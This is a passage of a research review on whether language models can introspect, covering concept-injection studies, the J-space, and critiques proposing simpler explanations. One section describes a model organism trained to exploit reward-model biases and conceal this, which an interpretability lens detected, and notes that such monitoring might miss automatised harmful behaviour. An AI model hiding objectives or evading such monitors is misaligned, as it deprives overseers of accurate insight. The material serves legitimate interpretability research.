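| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Training produced discrimination only when it contrasted good replies with bad ones. Training on good replies alone did not help, even when the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The subject of the replies hardly mattered. Discrimination still emerged when the researchers left out any one subject area, and training on any single area produced at least a little.

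Macar and colleagues did not find out how the contrast has this effect. One plausible explanation is that imitation makes good replies more probable without specifically discouraging bad ones, while a contrast also discourages bad replies, which often contain unsupported claims. The model could then learn to answer "no" to strange questions unless something inside it counts strongly against that answer. This fits Fornasiere and colleagues' finding that Olmo had a stronger tendency to say no after preference optimisation. If so, the base model is sensitive to some changes, and preference optimisation makes a "yes" informative by giving the model a default answer of "no".

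The assistant persona also helps but is not essential. Gemma detected injections less often when the researchers removed the labels "user" and "assistant" or swapped the two roles, but it still gave no false positives. When they presented the experiment as a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, the model began to describe injections that had not happened. It may have done so because the scene makes a better story if the AI notices an injected thought.

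### Detecting more than the model says

If the gates set a threshold, the network could detect an injection internally and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked whether the model had detected anything. The model could answer correctly only by using stored activations from the first part. Instead of sampling replies, the researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word, which can reveal effects too small to appear in a few hundred samples.

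By default, there was almost nothing to see. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

They then used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally converts the last layer's output into word scores and applies it to an earlier layer. This shows roughly what the model would say if the computation stopped there. Injected and ordinary runs began to differ at around layer 48 and differed most at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. That probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The same drop occurred with all the prompts they tried and in two larger models.

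Changing the prompt helped the model report more of what it detected. The researchers added a short document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-positive rate rose only to 0.8%. If the document had merely persuaded the model that it could introspect, both rates should have risen substantially.

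But accurate information was not necessary, and it did not always help. The best prompt for Qwen vaguely asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included meaningless filler text. It gave 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had altered its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth about its activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Given these results, the document probably did not teach Qwen how to examine itself. It may have made "yes" seem a more acceptable answer, which Qwen would then give mainly when there was some internal evidence for it.

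The injection also shifted answers to a few unrelated questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, but it hardly changed answers to plain factual questions. With some prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the introspection question. So part of the effect on the introspection question may come from the injection changing whatever answers the model is unsure about.

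When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen which of nine concepts they had injected, it almost always identified "programming" and often identified "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". The model had to answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to say the concept's name can't explain the right answers. Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests that the two have something in common in this model. The two larger models showed no significant correlation.

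Macar and colleagues also removed the "refusal direction" from Gemma3-27B's activations. Earlier research had found that this direction becomes active when a chat model declines a harmful request. Removing it raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The model also named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Post-training may teach models to deny having thoughts in much the same way it teaches them to refuse requests.

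It is less clear whether removing this direction made Gemma better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. The altered model's d′, which measures this ability, is about 1.8. The original model's d′ can't be calculated because its observed false-positive rate was zero. If its true rate was 1%, its d′ was about 1.1, and the improvement was large. If the true rate was 0.1%, its d′ was already about 1.85, so removing the direction didn't improve detection and only made the model more willing to report what it had detected.

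Training a "bias vector" gave a larger gain. This is a fixed list of numbers that the researchers add to the network's activations at one layer, whether or not there is an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others, where detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, still with no false positives. Because the vector is the same in both cases, it can't carry information about whether an injection has happened, so the network must already have had that information.

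These results don't show which part of training causes the suppression in the last layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may penalise models for claiming unusual abilities, that such claims may be rare in the text models learn from, or that models may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Macar and colleagues' gates would be a natural explanation, but nobody has checked whether Qwen has the same circuit.

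### Reporting whether something changed, and where

Transcoders only approximate the network, and Macar and colleagues relied on another model to grade free-form answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They took only the model's first output token as its answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, identified the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average. When nothing was injected, Qwen and Gemma answered "none" in nearly 90% of trials, but Llama did so in only 63%.

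To find attention heads that affected the answer, the researchers copied a head's output from a run with an injection into one without, or the reverse. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads, that influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influence which word it picks. They then combined gate head outputs from a run with an injection at one word with router head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models chose the word from the router heads' run in about 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

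This division allows a test of one of Lindsey's criteria, that a report should be more than a direct translation of an internal state into words. When Zou and colleagues set the gate heads to their values from an ordinary run, the models mostly kept answering "none", even with the router heads receiving the location of the injection. If an injection at the sixth word simply pushed the model to say "6", that information should have been enough to produce the answer. So there is a step that controls whether the model reports the location.

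Zou and colleagues call this indirect evidence, which seems right. It counts against a direct link from the injection to the label, but a simple alarm connected to a pointer would give the same result. There is a separate dispute about whether circuits like these count as introspection.

Different tasks probably explain why the study appears to conflict with Macar and colleagues' work, in which no single attention head mattered much and an MLP mattered most. Zou and colleagues changed the activations at one word and read the answer at the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry information from one position to another. In Lindsey's procedure, the injection continues up to and during the answer, so an MLP at the last position can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs, so the models may use both attention and MLPs.

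They also report that the models failed to locate random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, with accuracy between 0% and 7%, and reported no more changes than in ordinary trials. They take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But the comparison is uneven, because they searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best and did not select the random vectors. And Fornasiere and colleagues' models did detect random noise when it affected a whole sentence at every layer.

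Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with ones they located badly. Both kinds caused changes of similar size in the gate heads, but they differed more in how closely those changes matched what the heads respond to. A model may therefore miss a large change in its activations because no part of it responds to changes in that direction, which would help explain why success varies so much between concepts.

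### The J-space

Injections are artificial, and a developer is more likely to want to know which of a model's ordinary internal states it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues), which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines this question. It describes a small set of activation patterns, which the researchers call the J-space, that Claude models can report and deliberately change. The researchers worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

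The J-space takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of numbers that records how a small change in each input to a calculation would change each output. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

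Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer and position t′, which is either t or later. The average, J_ℓ, translates activations at layer ℓ into their typical effect on the last layer. The usual conversion into word scores, W_U, then gives a ranked list of words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where "norm" rescales the activations and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activations unchanged, and it works poorly in early layers because they do not encode information in the same way as the last one.

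The method averages across many contexts because, in a single prompt, a pattern might lead to the word "spider" for reasons peculiar to that prompt. A pattern that makes the model more likely to output "spider" across many contexts is one that the model is generally ready to put into words. The method gives one such pattern for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of combinations of a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25.

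### Tests of report, control and reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the J-space could still reflect what the model is doing without affecting it, as a scoreboard does with a game. To test this, the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, and the model then said it had been thinking of rugby.

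Because these patterns were chosen for their effect on words, it isn't surprising that they have one. To test whether the J-space was special, the researchers split ordinary steering vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they used it for the swap, at the same strength, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. With the outside part, this happened in 5% of trials, and in none when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

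An experiment with injected thoughts gave a similar result. The researchers began Sonnet 4.5's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model name the thought, so the experiment tested identification, not detection. With no injection, the model tended to say "elephant", which the J-lens showed was already active while the model was reading the question. Injecting "lightning" into the J-space at that stage made the model name "lightning" instead, but didn't cause it to use the word earlier in its answer. The default guess therefore seems to come from the model's activations, even though it is wrong as a report of an injection. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of Qwen's tendency to guess "apple".

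Models can also change the contents of the J-space when asked. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens showed "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the J-lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Similar instructions had no such effect on the model's representations outside the J-space.

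Silent reasoning provides the stronger evidence that the J-space does more than prepare words for output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider without saying so. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions. The model can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. But across a wider range of subjects, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and swaps of number words failed especially often.

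### What lies outside the J-space

Most of the model's activity is outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and many tasks do not need it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked the model to name the language, it said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

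In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. This required tracking how many characters each line contained, but no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines. A model can therefore use information without having it available to report, then make it available when asked.

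This gives a concrete reason a self-report might be incomplete. It also makes self-reports harder to interpret, because the number the model reports may not be the one that controls its behaviour. In this case, the two numbers came from the same text and usually agreed.

When the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at each position across many layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then keep the intermediate results in the text.

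Suppression also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect on the model's descriptions of an imaginary person's feelings while waiting for bad news. The J-space seems to support language about experience in general, so these descriptions are not evidence of a special ability to introspect.

Base models have a J-space too, but post-training changes what it contains. The researchers gave both versions of a model a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and no longer felt pain. In the base model, the J-lens showed words such as "pain" and "feels". In the post-trained model, it showed "unsafe" and "WARNING" before the model had finished reading the message.

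The nearest thing to a second-order representation appeared when Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about something. The forbidden concept usually came up anyway. In the post-trained model, "damn" also came up in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. This looks like the model noticing its own lapse, but the researchers warn that the words could be a response to the instruction itself, since they did not show that the lapse caused them.

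### What the critics said

The study's framework comes from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the finding a landmark but question how closely the J-space resembles a human workspace.

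The commentators objected, among other things, that information enters the human workspace all at once or not at all, and an early draft had not shown this for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but the activations settled on one country or the other from a little over a third of the way through the network. The commentators also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot compared with the three or four that people can hold in working memory. In later tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

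The brain's workspace is also supposed to have its own specialised neurons and to keep information active through feedback loops, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else and a transformer has no such loops within a single step. These differences matter to the debate about consciousness, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything.

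The J-lens has limits that matter when checking what a model says about itself. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "threat" and "user" could mean that the user is making a threat or is the target of one. Some lists make no sense, especially in early layers. Readers commenting on *A global workspace in language models*, a LessWrong post about the research, described odd results of this kind, including some from Lindsey's introspection prompt.

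The J-lens can reveal things that do not appear in a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a model organism that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in that of a version without the hidden objective. The logit lens found neither word. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a harmful behaviour might, with practice, become as automatic as breaking lines at the right width, and that the J-lens might then show nothing.

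## Could something simpler than introspection explain these results?

The experiments on injections and the J-space show that changing a model's activations can change what it reports about itself. Critics mostly accept this but dispute whether it shows introspection, because a model can be right about its activations for reasons that have little to do with monitoring them. Researchers can test most of these explanations, because each predicts a different result than introspection does in at least one experiment.

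### Clues in the text

In biofeedback, people watch a live reading of a bodily signal, such as their heart rate, and learn to regulate it. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea in *Language models are capable of metacognitive monitoring and control of their internal activations*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B one-sentence accounts of things people had done, such as telling a crying baby that they loved her, or that they hated her. For each sentence x, they took the model's activations at one layer, h(x), and scored them along a chosen direction w:

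s(x) = w · h(x).

Ji-An and colleagues then labelled each sentence as high or low according to its score. In a fresh conversation, the model read a list of labelled sentences and had to label a new one. It did considerably better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

Singh and colleagues point out a weakness in how the direction was chosen. In one version, Ji-An and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether an action was wrong, and used the classifier's direction as w. Sentences about wrongdoing therefore tended to get one label and innocent sentences the other, and anyone could spot that pattern by reading the labelled sentences, without access to the activations.

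Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-or-wrong labels at random before training the classifier. The resulting direction had no moral meaning, but a model that could read its own activations could in principle still learn to report it. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

In another version, w was the direction along which the activations varied most. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences' layer-0 representations, which encode the words before the network has processed them in context. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

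An arbitrary direction is a hard test, however. Nobody could report the activity of a random mixture of their own neurons, but we don't usually conclude from this that people can't introspect. Gurnee and colleagues' work on the J-space also suggests that models can report only a small part of their activity. So the shuffled labels show that the original result doesn't establish privileged access, but the model might still have such access to more meaningful states. Singh and colleagues don't claim that every version of the experiment would fail.

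They raise the same objection to a study of conflicting beliefs, *Indications of belief-guided agency and meta-cognitive monitoring in large language models* (2026), by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In one example, the prompt claims, on the authority of Encyclopedia Britannica, that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asks who made it. The model has learned in training that the answer is Nissan. To measure how strongly each belief was present, the researchers took an activation from every layer at every step of the model's answer. They inserted each one into a separate prompt that began "Sure, I will tell you about", and checked whether the model went on to mention Nissan or Fiat. The "belief dominance" of an answer b is the proportion of activations that brought it up:

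BD(b) = (1 / (n · L)) Σ_i Σ_l ψ_i,l(b),

where n is the number of steps, L is the number of layers, and ψ_i,l(b) is 1 if the activation from step i and layer l led the model to mention b, and 0 otherwise. A ten-step answer from a model with 80 layers supplies 800 activations. If 200 of them lead to "Fiat", its belief dominance is 0.25.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted these values into three bands, showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the band for new ones. Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers that received only two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat", with no sign that there was a conflict.

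| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true belief | Llama 3 70B, false belief | Gemma 3 27B, true belief | Gemma 3 27B, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given the true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up on something as simple as how common the names are, since that affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how easily the prompt can sway it. The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because each learned from 450 examples. The comparison shows that the input contained enough information to reach these scores, but not that the models used that information.

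Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, and the model then predicted a stronger false belief. This result doesn't rule out a simpler explanation either, because the injection would also affect a prediction based only on the names.

A better experiment would use labels that can't be predicted from the words. Researchers could discard every item whose label a classifier can predict from the text alone, or they could change the model's activations while keeping the words the same.

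### A drift towards "yes", or towards uncertainty

Concept injection doesn't change the words in the prompt, so clues in the text can't explain its results. But an injection affects much of what the network computes afterwards, including its answers to questions unrelated to injections.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought while it read a particular sentence, and then asked whether it had detected one. Instead of sampling replies, they compared the scores that the network gave to the two possible answers:

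D = score(YES) − score(NO).

If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^−D). Without an injection, D was −3.96, so the probability of "yes" was about 2%. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised D by 3.19 and the probability to about 32%. Adjusting for the model's initial preference for "no" makes this look like 97.3% accuracy at detecting injections.

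They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With the same strongest injection, D rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. The model had become more inclined to say "yes" to everything, which explained all of its apparent success.

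Lindsey also asked Claude Opus 4.1 control questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that counting answers can miss a shift like this one. Suppose an injection raises D by 3.2 for every question. If D starts at −3, the chance of "yes" rises from 5% to 55%. If D starts at −10, as it might for a question about whether the Earth is flat, the chance rises from about 0.005% to 0.1%, which nobody would notice in a few hundred replies. Control questions can rule out a general shift only if the model starts out about as sure of "no" on them as on the detection question, or if researchers compare the values of D directly.

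Sridharan compared the scores in 14 open models from five families. On average, injections moved the detection question only 0.013 further towards "yes" than the factual questions (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16). This average is a poor guide to any particular model, because the models differed widely. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the detection question moved 4.14 further towards "yes" than the factual questions, but in one with 32 billion it moved 2.83 less.

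The model's initial confidence predicted the shifts much better. Injections seemed to pull D towards zero, whether it started positive or negative. For example, if an injection halves D, −8 becomes −4 and +6 becomes +3. A model that was sure of "no" would then move towards "yes" simply because it had become less sure.

To test whether injections bias models towards "yes" or reduce their confidence, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking whether the trial was a control and whether the Earth is round. A bias towards "yes" would strengthen the correct answer about the Earth, whereas a loss of confidence would weaken it. Results varied by model. Answers to factual questions shifted strongly towards "no" in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but answers to both kinds of question shifted towards "yes" in the smallest Gemma. When Sridharan grouped the questions by initial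 confidence, most of these irregularities disappeared and confidence clearly moved towards zero.

A loss of confidence could also explain why two exactly opposite steering vectors were each able to make Gemma report an injection in Macar and colleagues' study. Either vector could lower the model's confidence enough to weaken its default answer of "no".

Sridharan also injected one concept while asking about another, for example injecting "masquerades" and asking whether the model had detected a thought about oceans. No model said "yes" significantly more readily when the concepts matched. Sridharan concludes that the reports fail two of Lindsey's criteria, which require that they come from a metacognitive representation and that the internal state influences them without passing through text the model has already written. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because each answer was the first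 word of the reply and the model had not yet written anything. The result is also what one would expect if, as Lederman and Mahowald had suggested, a model can tell that something has happened but not what.

When a model does name the right concept, Sridharan attributes this to "concept leakage" from the steering vector, which is still active while the model writes its reply. A researcher who had worked on the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replied under the post that leakage can't explain their results, because they had stopped steering before the model answered. Their nine-concept test gives a measure of how much got through, the mutual information between the injected concept X and the reported concept Y:

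I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer is 0 bits if the two are unrelated, and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if all nine concepts are equally likely and the model is always right. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 0.61 bits, which rose to 1.05 when the prompt explained how a model might introspect. With 1.05 bits, one could narrow nine equally likely options down to between four and five. The model is therefore far from identifying concepts reliably, but a general drift towards "yes" or a loss of confidence could not produce this result. Future experiments on naming concepts should therefore also stop the injection before the reply begins.

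Hahami and colleagues also found abilities that a greater willingness to say "yes" can't explain. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences, told the model that one sentence contained an injected thought and asked which. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. Llama answered correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

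Both abilities depended on injecting at an early layer, and accuracy fell to chance when the injection was made at later layers. When Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the altered sentence. In a version with five sentences, they used the logit lens to see what the model would have answered at each layer. Accuracy was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Later injections leave the network too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer.

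Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same general machinery as it does for ordinary text, with no special circuit for introspection. The model might also choose a disturbed sentence simply because it attracts attention. Fornasiere and colleagues checked for this in their experiments on noise by asking other questions about the same sentences, such as which was about animals. Localisation experiments with concepts need the same check.

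### Detecting that something is unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where its activations have been altered. A model that could detect only the unusualness would therefore score the same as one that could detect the alteration. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt makes the model's state unusual without anyone altering its activations. The user's message begins with about twenty lines telling the model, for instance, that it is obsessed with sushi and that sushi is the answer to everything, and then gives the usual explanation of the injection experiment.

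Singh and colleagues first let the models choose only between "injected" and "not injected". Like Claude in Lindsey's experiments, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B raised few false alarms and detected a fair number of injections. Singh and colleagues remark that if this were evidence of introspection, Llama would be substantially better at it than Claude. But Llama and Qwen also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials that had one and in 48.5% of gaslight trials.

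This version is hard to interpret, because the models had no way to say that the prompt had been manipulated. A page of instructions to think about sushi could reasonably count as an attempt to put a thought in the model's mind. In the more informative version, Singh and colleagues explained all three conditions and let the models choose between them. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

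| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected a thought" | "Manipulated the prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama often detected an injection, but it attributed the interference to the prompt nearly as often as to an injected thought. When it reported either kind of interference, it chose injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a gaslight prompt. Llama could distinguish the two only slightly, at best, and the results varied a lot between concepts. With the other wording, it did little better than chance and chose "injected a thought" more often regardless of what the researchers had done.

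Singh and colleagues take this to show that the models' reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. The results fit that explanation, but they may partly reflect poor reading. In more than half of the gaslight trials in the table, Llama reported that nothing had been done, although the manipulation was visible at the top of the prompt and could be recognised without introspection. A model that read the prompt carefully could identify the gaslight trials from the text and attribute any remaining oddity to an injection. The three-way test would therefore be more convincing with models that had first been shown to recognise a gaslight prompt when no injections were involved.

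A defender of the original experiment could also reply that detecting an anomaly with an internal cause is already introspection. Lindsey claims only "functional introspective awareness", and calls it highly unreliable and dependent on context. Suppose something in the network detects that the current activations are abnormal, and this causes the model to report it. That report would meet all four of Lindsey's criteria, because it is accurate and grounded, the influence is internal, and the network has registered a fact about its own state before the model puts it into words.

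This is a good reply, but it supports only a weaker report than the ones the models gave. A model with a general anomaly detector could truthfully say that its processing was unusual, but it would have no basis for saying that a researcher had injected a thought, since it would say the same after a strange prompt. Its success in the original experiment would depend on the researcher telling it that an injection was the only thing that could go wrong.

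Singh and colleagues accept that a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, so neither passing nor failing the three-way test would settle whether a model introspects in their strict sense. They would give more weight to an internal feature that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers when its processing has gone wrong.

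Researchers would also have to check that the feature represents interference and not something that often accompanies it. Injections tend to make activations larger, for example, so the feature might only be responding to size. To test this, a researcher could enlarge the activations through the prompt alone, then separately alter them directly without changing their size. A feature that represented interference should respond only to the direct changes.

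### Traces that are easy to read

Localisation avoids the problems with yes-or-no questions, but it may be an easy task. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tests how easy it is by comparing a model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's activations. The researchers used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released versions saved throughout its training. The model read nine numbered sentences and had to say which one the researchers had altered by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation. The researchers trained the probe on 288 labelled trials to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the last word of the prompt.

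After 8.4 billion tokens, very early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The network therefore contained the information long before the model could report it.

Some of the information was there before training. In a network with random weights, the probe still identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels it learned from. In a separate test, Rubin and colleagues gave random networks only the list of sentences, with no question, and made one alteration twice as strong. A probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Attention mixes information from earlier words into later ones even when the weights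 are random, so a large disturbance affects whatever comes after it.

A model that can report the location of an injection may therefore have learned only to detect an obvious trace. Rubin and colleagues conclude that this ability need not extend to the tasks people want introspection for, such as having a model explain its reasoning. The ability also does badly by the standard of Song and colleagues, who ask whether an outsider could get the same information with as little computation. An outsider with access to the activations could use a linear probe, and few methods take less computation.

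Still, a clear trace is not enough for the model to report it, since the early version of OLMo had one and answered at chance. The model learned to turn the trace into an answer later in pretraining, without any post-training. Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 reduced the finished base model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues caution that the model may not use the same features as the probe. Researchers could test this by removing the features the probe relies on and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

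Even an accurate report may depend on something other than the state it describes. Tang and colleagues, cited by Rubin and colleagues, found that models could report an internal signal correctly by relying on information correlated with it. Suppose a model has learned to report how strongly it represents danger. Descriptions of danger usually have a grim tone, so the model could usually answer correctly by tracking the tone. The mistake would become visible only when the tone didn't match the danger, as in a cheerful advertisement for a faulty heater. Tang and colleagues also found that training on interventions made models depend less on such correlated information. An experiment on introspection should therefore change the reported signal while holding related signals constant, and check that the report changes accordingly.

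In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Emilio Ferrara found a different mismatch. Linear probes could recover information about an intervention even when the models' statements about it were unreliable. A poor self-report is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information. The result is also a reason to use a suitable probe, where one exists, instead of the model's statements to learn what is happening inside it.

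### What outside researchers cannot test

In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of research on concept injection. The review, which Eleos AI Research also published, reproduces existing experiments on a wide range of models. It then tests how much various explanations that don't involve introspection can account for, and examines how models' accurate answers relate to their tendency to deny having mental states.

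Shiller finds the results "fairly messy". Other factors can account for much of what looks like metacognitive access, and Shiller thinks they generally weaken the case for it without settling the question. Part of Shiller's argument is that if there is no particular reason to expect current training methods to produce introspection, we should prefer a simpler explanation that fits most of the evidence. Someone who thinks introspection would help a model predict text or follow instructions could be less sceptical given the same results.

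*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports a failed attempt to reproduce Lindsey's results by injecting two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, at a single layer. Lederman and Mahowald searched many layers of the same model and found that it did detect injections. Because the results are so sensitive to the settings, a failure at one layer shows very little, and a success found by searching many settings needs a fresh test.

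None of the critics could test the Claude models that started the debate. Singh and colleagues say they could not replicate Lindsey's study directly because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access. Shiller argues that open models now show similar behaviour for less interesting reasons, which puts "the onus back on researchers with special access" to demonstrate that their models are different. That is reasonable, although the explanations for open models may not apply to Claude. Sridharan's scores differed so much between open models that predicting Claude's from them would be risky.

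Anthropic could resolve much of this by retesting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It could publish the scores for "yes" and "no" alongside the sampled answers, and include control questions on which the models start out equally sure of "no". It could also add a gaslight condition and stop the injection before the reply. Lindsey's 20% success rate includes naming the concept, so stopping the injection early would show how much of that rate came from the injection leaking into the reply.

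## Are the reasons a model gives for its decisions the real ones?

Researchers can check a model's claim to notice an injected thought against their record of what they injected, but they have no such record of why a model recommended a product or misread some code. The model's explanation for such a decision is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers test it by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the decision changes.

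### Testing a stated reason

In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than `max`, then adds `min`. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 replies to the same prompt, and 26 misstated the range.

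Suppose Gemma explained that the names `max` and `min` had misled it, because they sound like the limits of a range. A researcher could test this by renaming them `a` and `b`, leaving everything else alone and collecting 30 more replies. Karvonen and colleagues did so, and only one reply contained the error:

effect of the names = 26/30 − 1/30 ≈ 83 percentage points.

The standard error is about 7 points, so luck can't explain the difference. The names were the main cause, so the explanation would have been right. Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when shown the function by itself, so it would have been wrong to blame the rest of the script.

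In further edits, Gemma was wrong 57% of the time when the names were `upper` and `lower`, and 20% of the time when they were `range` and `offset`. Replacing one of the original names was enough to prevent most of the errors, so the mistake mostly depended on having both. The test is less reliable when either of two causes would be enough by itself, because removing one changes nothing and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it played no part.

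Some results are harder to classify. When the user asked Gemma to look for bugs, the error rate fell from 87% to 43%. The AI system running the investigation had considered whether Gemma was keeping quiet about a bug to seem helpful, and listed that explanation as refuted. That seems premature, since the error rate had halved, although the request may just have made Gemma read the code more carefully.

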